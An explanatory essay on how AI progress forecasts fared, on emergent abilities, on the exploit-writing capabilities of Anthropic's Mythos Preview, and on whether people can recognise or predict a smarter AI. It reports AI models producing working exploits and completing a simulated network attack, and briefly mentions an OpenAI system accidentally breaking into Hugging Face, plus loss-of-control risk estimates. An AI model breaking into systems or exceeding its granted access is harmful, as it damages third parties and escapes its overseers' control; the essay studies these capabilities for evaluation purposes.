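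The reasons respondents gave help explain the misses. On Cybench, some said only that the problems were hard, without extending the trend in past scores. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because of the scrutiny they would bring. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents argued that companies were training their models specifically for this test, and that scores tend to climb fast once they pass the halfway point.

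Epoch's analyst thought these arguments were sound and was puzzled that the score had stopped near 81%. He doubted that faulty problems were the cause, since he estimated that they made up only 5 to 10% of the benchmark. But when OpenAI audited the benchmark in February 2026, it found that at least 59.4% of 138 problems that models often failed had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%, so a model that passed every problem except these would score about 84%. The respondents' forecasts may have been too high more because of faulty tests than because they overestimated the models.

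Revenue was the largest miss, partly because the starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date. It relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, and the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents also assumed that revenue would grow two- to threefold in a year, but it grew 4.8-fold. Even from the correct starting figure, threefold growth would have given only $19.2 billion.

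AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance to a rise from low to medium in cybersecurity and 65% to the same rise in models' ability to act on their own. Both happened. So did a rise from medium to high for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which the median respondent gave only a 30% chance. Epoch counts this as an underestimate, but a single event with a 30% chance is weak evidence for that. A higher rating also doesn't necessarily mean that a capability was proven, since developers added safeguards in 2025 when they could not rule out the danger.

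### Forecasts that came due in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public since the summer of 2025. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a skilled human needs. The longest that METR had measured by then was 1.5 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median forecasts as 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. Such measurements have limits, but progress close to what the forecasters expected over eight months appeared on METR's chart less than three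 weeks after the survey opened.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) is the widest review of such forecasts. Benjamin Todd, who writes about the arrival of advanced AI, joined a forecasting panel in August 2025 and scored his own answers and other people's. He expected AI to reach 32% on the maths benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, more than most panellists did. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of programming contests, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

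Todd had argued in early 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, so the conclusion that almost everyone underestimated the speed of AI progress supports his own view. He also chose which forecasts to review. But he includes his own wrong forecasts, and anyone can check the numbers. Epoch published a corrected version of FrontierMath in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of the problems, so scores from before and after that date come from slightly different tests.

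The largest gap between forecasts and events was in mathematics, although the most famous example is still unconfirmed. The median researcher in the December 2024 survey expected AI to solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize, in about 2054. According to VentureBeat, the researchers surveyed a year earlier had said 27 years, which means 2050. So the expected date moved about four years later in a year when AI was improving quickly. Alexander's explanation predicts this, since both panels put the event a little under thirty years away.

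In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved one of the seven Millennium problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for how fluids flow. Todd says that AI "seems to have" solved it but that formal validation could take several years, so forecasts about Millennium problems remain open until mathematicians have checked the proof. He also writes that AI had solved hundreds of other important problems by October, but the *Economist* article he links to attributes that claim to OpenAI. Todd had put the chance of a Millennium problem being solved by the end of 2027 at 7%. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, had predicted this kind of progress, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

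The Olympiad result and the FrontierMath scores are enough to argue that forecasters underestimated AI in mathematics, even without the disputed proof. Both came years before most forecasters expected.

A few people did predict this pace or a faster one. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and then improves rapidly. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* later compared the scenario with events. Measured by METR's estimates of the length of tasks AI can complete with 80% reliability, progress was 0.66 times as fast as in the scenario's original graph. That graph contained an error, and progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a corrected version. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion, but its market value fell behind the scenario's.

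Todd cites a later estimate that events overall have moved 70 to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. At 80% of the pace, an event that the scenario places four years after publication would take five. *AI 2027* therefore overestimated the speed of AI progress, but by much less than the typical expert underestimated it. Its revenue forecast was too low, with the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

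### Where people expected too much

Until about 2022, forecasts of AI progress showed no overall bias, according to Javier Prieto's *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023). It examined 69 resolved questions from a contest that the foundation Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019 on the forecasting site Metaculus. Forecasters underestimated AI's performance on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies, though chance could explain that error. When a forecast was too optimistic, it was usually far too optimistic, with the result more likely to fall in the lowest tenth of the forecast range than anywhere else in its lower half.

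This could mean that AI does surprisingly well on tidy tests and matters less than expected elsewhere, though Prieto doubts that his data are strong enough to show it. Many of the computing questions were about the world's 500 largest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in a half-year depends on when conferences are held. Most of the questions also had deadlines before ChatGPT's release or soon after it.

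There is better evidence that people overestimated how useful AI was to programmers. In a 2025 METR trial, AI tools slowed experienced software developers down, although experts had expected them to speed the work up clearly. The trial came out after *AI 2027*, and in a discussion of their grading, the AI Futures Project team conceded that they had overestimated how much AI helped in early 2025. They now think AI helped about as much in late 2025 as they had thought it did at the start of the year. Their original estimate was therefore well over half a year too early, though they remain very unsure how much AI helped in absolute terms.

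Forecasters can correctly predict an AI's benchmark score but misjudge how much the AI will help developers, because benchmark tasks are cleaner than real work. Epoch points out that in RE-Bench, the AI works on one problem at a time and gets a clear score for each attempt. A developer in a company works on millions of lines of code that other people are changing at the same time.

The heads of AI companies also tended to promise too much, according to Todd, though not by much. Developments they predicted within six months usually took six to eighteen. Most experts expect far slower progress than these executives do, according to Portfolio's account of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel.

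Most forecasters were right about AI's economic effects, though the economy is sometimes cited as proof that they fell for hype. Todd and most of the panel expected no large effects on total output or employment by now, and there have been none. Most panellists underestimated everyday use, expecting AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, when the actual figure was 5.7%. Some respondents to the AI Digest survey overestimated public concern, expecting job losses and safety fears to make AI a leading public issue within a year.

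### Why simple extrapolation is hard to beat

The Forecasting Research Institute compared the forecasts from its 2022 tournament with two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The typical individual, whether expert or superforecaster, beat neither rule.

This comparison covers all 38 resolved questions, not only those about AI, and the choice of questions favoured the rules. Many were about unlikely events that did not happen, such as the use of a weapon, or about quantities that change slowly. A forecaster who gives an unlikely event a 3% chance because they can imagine how it might come about scores worse than a rule that gives it almost no chance, unless the event happens.

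People's forecasts also contain random error, which extrapolating a trend by a fixed rule avoids. Suppose everybody in a group underestimates a benchmark score by 6 points for the same reason, and each person also strays by about 8 points at random. One person's typical error is then √(6² + 8²) = 10 points. Taking the median of a hundred people's forecasts removes almost all the random error, leaving an error of about 6 points. An extrapolated trend beats the typical individual whenever its error is below 10 points, even if it is cruder than that person's reasoning. In the tournament, taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation but still did not beat the trend.

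The swings on Metaculus show how large the noise can be. One of its most popular questions is when an AI will pass a set of tests of general ability. Alexander describes how users brought the date forward by about 20 years after OpenAI released GPT-3, pushed it back by 15 years for no clear reason, and then brought it forward again in April 2022. That last change was a response to a Google paper on a larger model, PaLM, which mostly confirmed a trend they already knew about.

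Taking the median of a group's forecasts can't correct an error that everyone shares, and discussion can spread an error through the group. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters both estimated that the most expensive training run of 2030 would cost between $100 million and $180 million. The Planned Obsolescence post, written in 2023, called this a massive underestimate and predicted that a run would pass $1 billion by 2025. A reader of the tournament's report noticed that the experts' estimates started much higher than the superforecasters' and fell after the two groups talked.

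Forecasters who extrapolate still have to judge which trend to extend. Todd's early forecasts were too low partly because AI had begun to improve faster in 2024 and he could not tell whether this would last. He often assumed a rate halfway between the old and the new, but the faster rate continued. He also read benchmark scores on the wrong scale. If the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve as ability increases, a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who sees a score rise from 2% to 4% and expects it to gain only another 2 points will therefore be far too low.

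The trend available to forecasters is sometimes misleading. When researchers introduced the MATH benchmark in January 2021, they observed that scores rose very slowly as models got larger, and concluded that substantial progress would need better algorithms as well as larger models. Extending that trend would have given little indication that a model would score 50% only 17 months later. Extrapolation didn't make the revenue forecasts accurate either, because the companies grew faster than they had before.

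### Why accurate forecasters disagree about long-run risk

The Forecasting Research Institute hoped to use its tournament to find out whose views on this century's dangers deserve the most trust. If people who were right about 2024 had been more worried about AI than others, or less worried, that would have been a reason to move towards their views. But the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

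This result is weaker than it sounds because the participants differed little in accuracy (the gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations) and a score from 38 questions is partly luck. With 169 people at most, a correlation has to exceed about 0.15 to stand out from chance. Suppose true forecasting skill correlated at 0.3 with concern about AI, but only a fifth of the variation in scores reflected skill. The correlation in the data would then be about 0.3 × √0.2 ≈ 0.13, and the institute would probably have missed it.

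The two kinds of question also call for different knowledge. Forecasting a MATH score well requires a feel for benchmark trends. Estimating the risk from AI requires judging whether high scores lead to systems that can replace people, whether such systems would do what their makers want, and how governments and companies would react. Epoch gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who expects human-level AI to take decades. Much of their disagreement is about how much we can learn from benchmarks rather than how fast scores will rise. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to surpass humans by 2030 did forecast higher scores than the rest, but the two groups were about equally accurate.

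People's accuracy in forecasting benchmark results therefore gives no reason to dismiss either those who worry about AI or those who do not. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and lasting loss of human control, up from 5% a year before. The organisers warn that even experts may be unreliable about an unprecedented risk.

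Some of the tournament's questions that resolve in 2030 are closer to the real disagreement. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a human's) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and domain experts gave it 9%.

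## Why can a capability appear suddenly when progress is steady?

Forecasters can extend a trend when a quantity changes regularly, as the loss of language models does. These models learn by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). A model's loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that the loss falls as a power law in model size, training data and computing. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. In a power law, each tenfold increase in computing multiplies the loss by the same factor, so a developer can train a few small models and extend the trend to estimate the loss of a far more expensive one.

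A forecast of a model's loss does not determine which tasks the model will master, because the loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and that a new model raises the probability of the right answer from 1% to nearly 100%. The loss on those tokens falls by ln 100 ≈ 4.6, but the average loss falls by less than 0.0005, which is too little to notice on a graph even though the model has learned arithmetic.

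### Fifty steps in a row

Many tasks count as done only if every step succeeds. If a task has 50 steps, and errors are independent and never repaired, a system that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes 0.95^50 ≈ 8% of tasks. At 99% per step, it finishes about 61%. Someone who looks only at finished tasks sees a system that nearly always failed begin to succeed more often than not, although its accuracy per step rose by only four points. If each new model makes half as many errors per step as the one before, starting from 10%, successive models finish 0.5%, 8%, 28%, 53% and 73% of tasks.

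Error recovery changes these numbers a great deal. A system that errs on 5% of steps but repairs four out of five of its errors leaves a lasting error on only 1% of steps, so it finishes 61% of tasks. A system can therefore go from 8% to 61% by learning to repair its errors, without making fewer of them. Errors may also cluster. A system that gets every step right on 95% of tasks and every step wrong on the rest is still 95% reliable per step, but it finishes 95% of tasks. The 8% figure assumes that errors are independent and never repaired, so it is a poor guide to real systems unless someone has checked both assumptions.

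Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a test with this structure, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* compares two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished the attack. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, completed 22 steps on average and finished the attack in three of ten runs.

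*How good is Mythos?*, a blog post, objects that this was not a large jump, since Opus 4.6 had completed 28 steps in its best run. A rough calculation supports the objection. If every step were equally hard and a run ended at its first failure, an average of 16 steps would imply about 95% reliability per step, and the model would finish about 22% of runs. An average of 22 steps would imply nearly 98% reliability per step, and the model would finish about 46% of runs. A model with a 22% chance of finishing would still fail ten times in a row about 9% of the time, so the change from never finishing to sometimes finishing may be partly due to the small number of runs.

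### Reading scores in log-odds

Scores on benchmarks made of separate problems also tend to rise slowly and then fast. In the standard model of ability, equal gains in ability produce equal gains in the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)). A rise from 2% to 4% adds 0.71 to the log-odds and a rise from 10% to 20% adds 0.81, so the two require similar gains in ability. A rise from 10% to 12% adds only 0.20. Forecasters who count in percentage points, as Todd did at first, therefore underestimate the later rise.

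Forecasters who expect a score to rise by the same number of points each period make larger errors over longer forecasts. Suppose a system scores 2% and its odds of success double every six months. After six months it scores about 4%, so a forecaster who adds two points per half-year expects 14% after three years, but the system will score about 57%. Near the top of the scale, the same assumption makes steady progress look like a slowdown, because a rise from 90% to 95% is only five points but more than doubles the odds of success.

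Log-odds don't help in every case. If some of a benchmark's problems are faulty, scores level off below 100% no matter how capable the models become. And a score of zero has no finite log-odds, so it doesn't show how close a model is to its first success.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of abilities that smaller models lacked and larger ones had. They called these abilities emergent and concluded that nobody could predict them by extrapolating from smaller models. On a basic arithmetic test, for example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

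Experts can misread a flat score. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be the cause. Further scaling later brought Google's PaLM above chance on the same test, without the changes GPT-3's developers had proposed.

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that such jumps come from how researchers score answers. If a sum has a five-digit answer and only a perfect answer counts, a model that improves from 50% to 90% accuracy on each digit goes from 3% to 59% on the whole answer. When they gave partial credit, the curves became smooth. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, his university's AI institute, that emergent abilities exist only because of the choice of metric.

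Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument, warning that all-or-nothing scoring can hide gradual gains. On six tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer improved while the score stayed near chance, but they could not use this improvement to predict when the score would rise sharply. They also pointed to jumps on classification tasks, where a model picks one of a few answers, so a lack of partial credit does not explain the jumps.

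Later studies found jumps that remain when the metric is changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measured the probability that models gave to the correct answer on exam questions over the course of training. This probability began to improve only once the loss had fallen below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared small models that learned addition from different random starting points. On longer sums, their results fell into separate clusters, even on a continuous measure of error, so a forecast for any one such model can only give a probability.

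The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) objects to the threshold that Schaeffer and colleagues used for calling a change emergent. A series of scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from four models of increasing size would not have met it, even though the last step is 3.6 in log-odds, more than four times as large as either of the others.

The choice of metric matters less to someone worried about harm. A burglar who knows three digits of a four-digit code can't open the door until he has the fourth. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction in hacking. A program that triggers a flaw in software shows only that the flaw is reachable, while a working exploit uses the flaw to do damage. A smooth metric can show people that a model is getting close to producing a working exploit, but the harm may still arrive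 all at once when it succeeds.

The point at which a model becomes dangerous depends on who is using it. A criminal who can do the last four steps of a 32-step attack himself only needs a model that can do the first 28. Tests that count only attacks the model completes without help will therefore miss some of the danger.

### Predicting scores on particular tasks

Schaeffer's argument gave researchers reason to look for smooth quantities that predict task scores, but the results up to 2025 were poor. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39%. On the others, performance was erratic, showed no trend, worsened with scale or took off suddenly. One common-sense test showed a clean trend in one group's experiments but an irregular one in another's, which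 offered fewer answer choices. Some of the irregularity came from how the studies were designed. A reading test, for instance, seemed to have no trend only because the models in one study were too similar. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) likewise describes accuracy as often predictable in controlled settings but much less so across models trained in different ways.

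A newer method gets information from models that still fail a task. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) run a worked solution through a model and record how highly it ranks each next token. A model that cannot solve the problem alone may still give the crucial steps a high probability. Measures built from these records forecast accuracy later in training, over an 18-fold increase in computing, with about half the error of existing methods. They also ranked 18 models on hard reasoning tests with a correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.36 for the loss.

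van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, give the failing model help, such as part of a worked solution. They found that accuracy rises smoothly with the amount of help, H, in much the same way as it rises with the scale of the model, C. In its simplest form, their law is

accuracy = σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z).

They fit the three β values to small models given varying amounts of help, then set the help, H, to zero to predict how a large model will do alone. In one test, the help came from a stronger model that had the solution and nudged the small models' answers. The small models were trained with at most 10^20 arithmetic operations, and the method used them to forecast how a model trained with 10^23 would score on school mathematics problems. The forecast was within 3 percentage points of the true score of 25.9%, while a standard forecast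 from the same small models was 13 points too low.

Standard forecasts could also be far too high. The standard method used two small models in the Qwen2.5 family to predict that a larger model would score nearly 100% on competition mathematics, but it scored 12%. The forecast using hints was off by 3 points. Across all the models and benchmarks in the study, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

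These results are good, but they cover a narrow range of tests. The method needs correct worked solutions. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried it on single questions, not on long tasks or safety tests. Only one of their five model families was designed for studying scale. On that family, the average error rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points when they used one training run at each size instead of several, and developers rarely repeat an expensive run. Researchers also have to choose a task before they can forecast its score, so neither method would reveal a capability that nobody had thought to test.

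### A hacking skill that nobody trained for

Anthropic says it "did not explicitly train" Claude Mythos Preview to hack, and that the skill followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*). The system card, a report Anthropic released with the model, describes a striking leap on many benchmarks, which fits a general improvement. The explanation is plausible, because a programmer who can find and repair a flaw already knows much of what an attacker needs. But it is the developer's own account, and the model's ordinary coding exercises could still have included security problems, since Anthropic only rules out explicit training.

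Anthropic had not set out to build the skill, but it had been watching for it. A month earlier, it had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. In one of its tests, Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. In the same test, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. In another test, researchers ran the models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash on a scale of one to five. Opus 4.6 reached level three once and went no higher. Mythos Preview reached level five on ten targets, which means it gained complete control over what the program does next. Anthropic's testers found the skill before a general release, and the company gave the model only to selected partners at first.

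Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gives an outside estimate of the jump. Epoch combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and compared new models with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

That index mostly measures how well models exploit flaws, and Epoch is less sure that Mythos Preview was a leap forward in finding them. Serious flaws reported at 21 organisations in May 2026 were 262% above the 2025 level, but Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in free use of the model, which paid for a lot of searching. In curl, a heavily audited program that other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

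AISI's estimates show how hard it was to predict the jump by extending a trend. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it shortened this estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

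### Would better measurement have removed the surprise?

Better tests would have removed part of the apparent suddenness. Cheng and colleagues, who work on these tests at Anthropic, acknowledge that no public benchmark for exploits was hard enough for Mythos Preview when the model came out. Epoch adds that many of the benchmarks people first used to compare it with GPT-5.5 were nearly saturated, which hid the gap between the two models. Some outside tests also used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

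Two harder benchmarks appeared soon afterwards. ExploitBench covers 41 flaws in the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser, and it divides an attack into 16 capabilities, so models get credit for partial progress. Every model tested could trigger the flaws, but only Opus 4.6 and later models got any further. If defenders had had those results in February 2026, they would have known that models were starting to do more than trigger flaws.

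The size of the next step would still have surprised them. Mythos Preview gained full control through 21 of the 41 flaws, while no other model with the same standard tools did so through any. ExploitGym, the other new benchmark, has 898 flaws, of which Opus 4.6 exploited 15 and Mythos Preview 157. That is a rise from 1.7% to 17.5%, or 2.5 in log-odds, between models released about two months apart. In log-odds, the rise is three and a half times the step from 2% to 4%, so neither partial credit nor a better scale turns this jump into steady progress.

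More frequent testing might have made the change look more gradual. A model changes throughout its training, but outsiders usually see only a few versions. When AISI tested a later version of Mythos Preview, it finished the 32-step attack in six runs out of ten, compared with three for the earlier version. It also completed a second simulated attack that the earlier version had failed.

By July 2026 the new tests had made at least one event less surprising. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that benchmark results and expert assessments already implied that the leading models could carry out such a break-in, though the details would have been hard to predict. Epoch published this with hindsight, the day after OpenAI's disclosure, but it cites older evidence.

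A score also gives little idea of how a model will succeed. Seunghyun Lee, a co-creator of ExploitBench, once discussed a possible attack on a flaw with the person who had written an earlier exploit for it, but they quickly dismissed the plan as too complex. Mythos Preview used that plan, and its exploit worked more reliably than the publicly known ones.

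## Can people recognise an intelligence greater than their own?

Seunghyun Lee had at least thought of the plan that Mythos Preview used. It may be even harder to recognise a greater intelligence when nobody else has had its ideas.

Early in his career, the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge published "Bookworm, Run!", a story about a chimpanzee with artificially boosted intelligence, and then tried a similar story about the first boosted human. The editor John Campbell rejected it and told him that neither he nor anyone else could write that story. A writer can make a character rich without being rich himself, but he has to think of a brilliant plan to put it on the page. He can narrow the gap a little by spending a month on a decision that the character makes in a second.

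### Unpredictable moves and a predictable result

Arbital, an online encyclopedia for which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote many articles, applies Vinge's point to machines. Its article *Vinge's Principle* says that where perfect play is out of reach, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. The article's example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's next move could play at least as well by making that move. Deep Blue's programmers couldn't predict its moves this way, but they knew it would try to win and would beat almost anybody.

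Yudkowsky uses the term "Vingean uncertainty" for being unsure what a smarter agent will do while being fairly sure that it will reach its goal. This differs from uncertainty about dice. Suppose an observer gives a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and a second machine picks its moves at random using those same probabilities. Her forecast of the next move is identical for both machines, yet she expects Deep Blue to win and the random machine to lose. If Deep Blue plays a move that she thought very unlikely, she should suspect that the move is better than it looks, whereas the same move from the random machine is probably as bad as it looks.

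That reasoning works only if the observer already knows whether the machine is brilliant. An observer who is still trying to find out will see strange moves whether it is brilliant or not.

A related idea is cognitive uncontainability, when people cannot hold in mind all the options an agent might use. Noughts and crosses is small enough for a person to play perfectly, so even a superhuman player can only draw. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes a strong form, in which the agent knows facts that people don't, and they would not recognise its solution if they saw it. People in the 11th century could have understood cooling a house with river water, but not a drawing of an air conditioner, because they lacked the physics that explains why it works. The article also warns that a weaker agent can be unpredictable if it searches among options that people tend to overlook, so surprising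 behaviour does not show that an agent is superior.

Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* concludes that people may be unable to set a low upper limit on what an agent more intelligent than they are could achieve, just as people in the 10th century could not have set one on 20th-century technology. Whether people can set such a limit depends on how well they know the domain. Chemists can be confident that no ordinary chemical reaction will turn lead into gold, however clever its designer, but nobody has comparable knowledge of what might persuade a human being.

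### Does Yampolskiy's proof work?

In *Unpredictability of AI*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2019) turns Vinge's point into a proof by contradiction. He defines a superintelligence as a system smarter than any person. If a person could accurately predict its decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the superintelligence. This contradicts the definition, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

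The argument is sound, or nearly sound, against a person who claims to predict every decision, unaided and in time to act on it. It fails against more modest claims. A beginner can predict a grandmaster's move when only one move is legal, and even predicting most moves would not make the beginner a grandmaster. If the beginner predicts each move with 95% accuracy and the errors are independent, he will match all the moves of a 40-move game only about 13% of the time (0.95^40). His errors will probably come in the difficult positions that decide the game.

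Predicting outcomes takes even less skill. A spectator could bet on Deep Blue and win nearly every time without knowing how the pieces move. Yampolskiy accepts this, since he defines unpredictability as the inability to predict specific actions precisely and consistently, and allows that people can still do better than chance. He also quotes two critics of Vinge. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expects that people could use economic reasoning to predict some of the behaviour of competing superintelligences, and Michael Nielsen would use the laws of physics to rule out some possibilities.

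A reader of the Arbital article also objected that a person could predict Deep Blue's exact moves by working through its calculations on paper. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person working through one position a second would need over six years to reproduce one second of its calculations. Arbital avoids the objection by adding the condition "without machine aid". But developers can use machines to run a second copy of a system, which will make the same decisions as the original if it gets the same inputs and the same random numbers. The person who starts the copy doesn't need to be clever, but does have to think of the right situation to put it in.

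Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability will always make completely safe AI impossible. This doesn't follow from the proof, because a guarantee of safety is about outcomes. A programmer who cannot predict a chess program's next move can still prove that it will never move a bishop like a knight. It is much harder to say whether anyone can prove something as useful about an advanced AI.

### How professionals judged AlphaGo

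In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program by Google's DeepMind, beat the European champion, Fan Hui, at the board game Go, winning all five formal games and three of five faster, informal ones. DeepMind published the games in January 2016 and arranged a match for March against Lee Sedol of South Korea, who had won 18 international titles. Professionals who studied the games judged AlphaGo a competent player that made mistakes Lee would punish, and most who commented expected him to win. Lee predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1, but he lost 4–1.

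The professionals had probably judged the October games well. Go and chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, in which a player rated D points above an opponent wins with probability

P = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)).

DeepMind later rated the October version of AlphaGo at 3,144 and the March version at 3,739, while Lee's rating was roughly 3,500. At those ratings, the October version would have won about one game in nine against him, and the March version about four in five. DeepMind used the match to help set its scale, so the March estimate was bound to fit the result fairly well. The October estimate still suggests that Lee was right about the player he had studied. He erred more in forecasting than in judging, because he treated AlphaGo like a human professional, whose strength would hardly change in five months.

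People watching the second game had trouble judging move 37. AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where players were conventionally taught that it would give Lee too much territory along the side. Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank who was commentating in English, said he did not know whether the move was good or bad, and his co-host said he had thought it was a mistake. Lee took more than ten minutes to reply. AlphaGo estimated that a human would play the move about one time in 10,000. Fan Hui found it strange at first and then beautiful. The stone proved valuable as the game went on, and AlphaGo won.

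Redmond's doubt was reasonable given what he could see. Three days later, in the fourth game, Lee found a brilliant move, and AlphaGo answered with a series of moves that also looked bizarre. These were blunders, and AlphaGo lost the game. A spectator who had learned from move 37 to trust AlphaGo's odd moves would have been wrong to trust these.

After AlphaGo's first win, Ke Jie of China, then the top-ranked player in the world, said that it might beat Lee Sedol but could not beat Ke himself. He lost 3–0 to a later version in May 2017.

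### The bug that Kasparov took for depth

People can also mistake an error for genius. In a popular story about Kasparov's 1997 match against Deep Blue, he took a bug in the program for profound calculation, lost his nerve and then lost the match.

The first part of the story is well supported. Just before resigning the first game to Kasparov, Deep Blue made a pointless rook move. Murray Campbell, one of its builders, told the statistician Nate Silver for *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that a bug had made the program choose a move at random. Frederic Friedel, who was helping Kasparov, recalled that they looked for a reason for the move that evening. They found that the more natural move led to checkmate some twenty moves later, and decided that Deep Blue must have seen this.

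There is much less evidence that the bug decided the match. Kasparov later complained mostly about the second game, in which Deep Blue passed up a chance to win pawns and played a quiet positional move that he thought a computer would not find. The program had chosen that move by its normal search. Analysts soon found a line that they believed would have drawn the game from the position in which Kasparov resigned, so he may well have given the machine too much credit. But the match was still level after five games, and he lost the sixth after a mistake in the opening.

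How an observer should interpret a strange move depends on what else they know about the player. Suppose a brilliant player makes a move that looks like a blunder once in 50 moves, and a mediocre player once in 10. One such move should shift the odds fivefold towards the player being mediocre. An observer who started at even odds should now think there is a one in six chance that the player is brilliant. If earlier results had already made the player twenty times as likely to be brilliant as mediocre, brilliant would still be four times as likely after the strange move. The commentators at move 37 had seen AlphaGo beat Lee the day before, which gave them reason to hesitate before calling the move a blunder. Kasparov had just beaten Deep Blue, so he had less reason to look for hidden depth.

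### Twenty wins in twenty games

Counting results is a way to judge a player without understanding its moves. It works well as long as the player sometimes loses.

Suppose a program wins 20 games out of 20. If its true chance of winning each game is p, the chance of a perfect record is p^20. The lowest p that still gives a perfect record a 5% chance is 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.861. Turning the Elo formula round gives

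D = 400 × log₁₀(p/(1 − p)) = 400 × log₁₀(0.861/0.139) ≈ 317.

If a program wins all 20 games against an opponent, we can be 95% confident that it is at least 317 Elo points stronger. The result sets no upper limit, because a program 800 points stronger would probably win all 20 games, and one 5,000 points stronger almost certainly would. Winning 200 games out of 200 would raise the lower limit only to about 730 points and would still set no upper limit.

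By the same calculation, AlphaGo's 5–0 win over Fan Hui showed only that it was at least 34 points stronger than him. The 4–1 win over Lee is weaker evidence than its fame suggests, because a program about 110 points *below* Lee would do that well 5% of the time.

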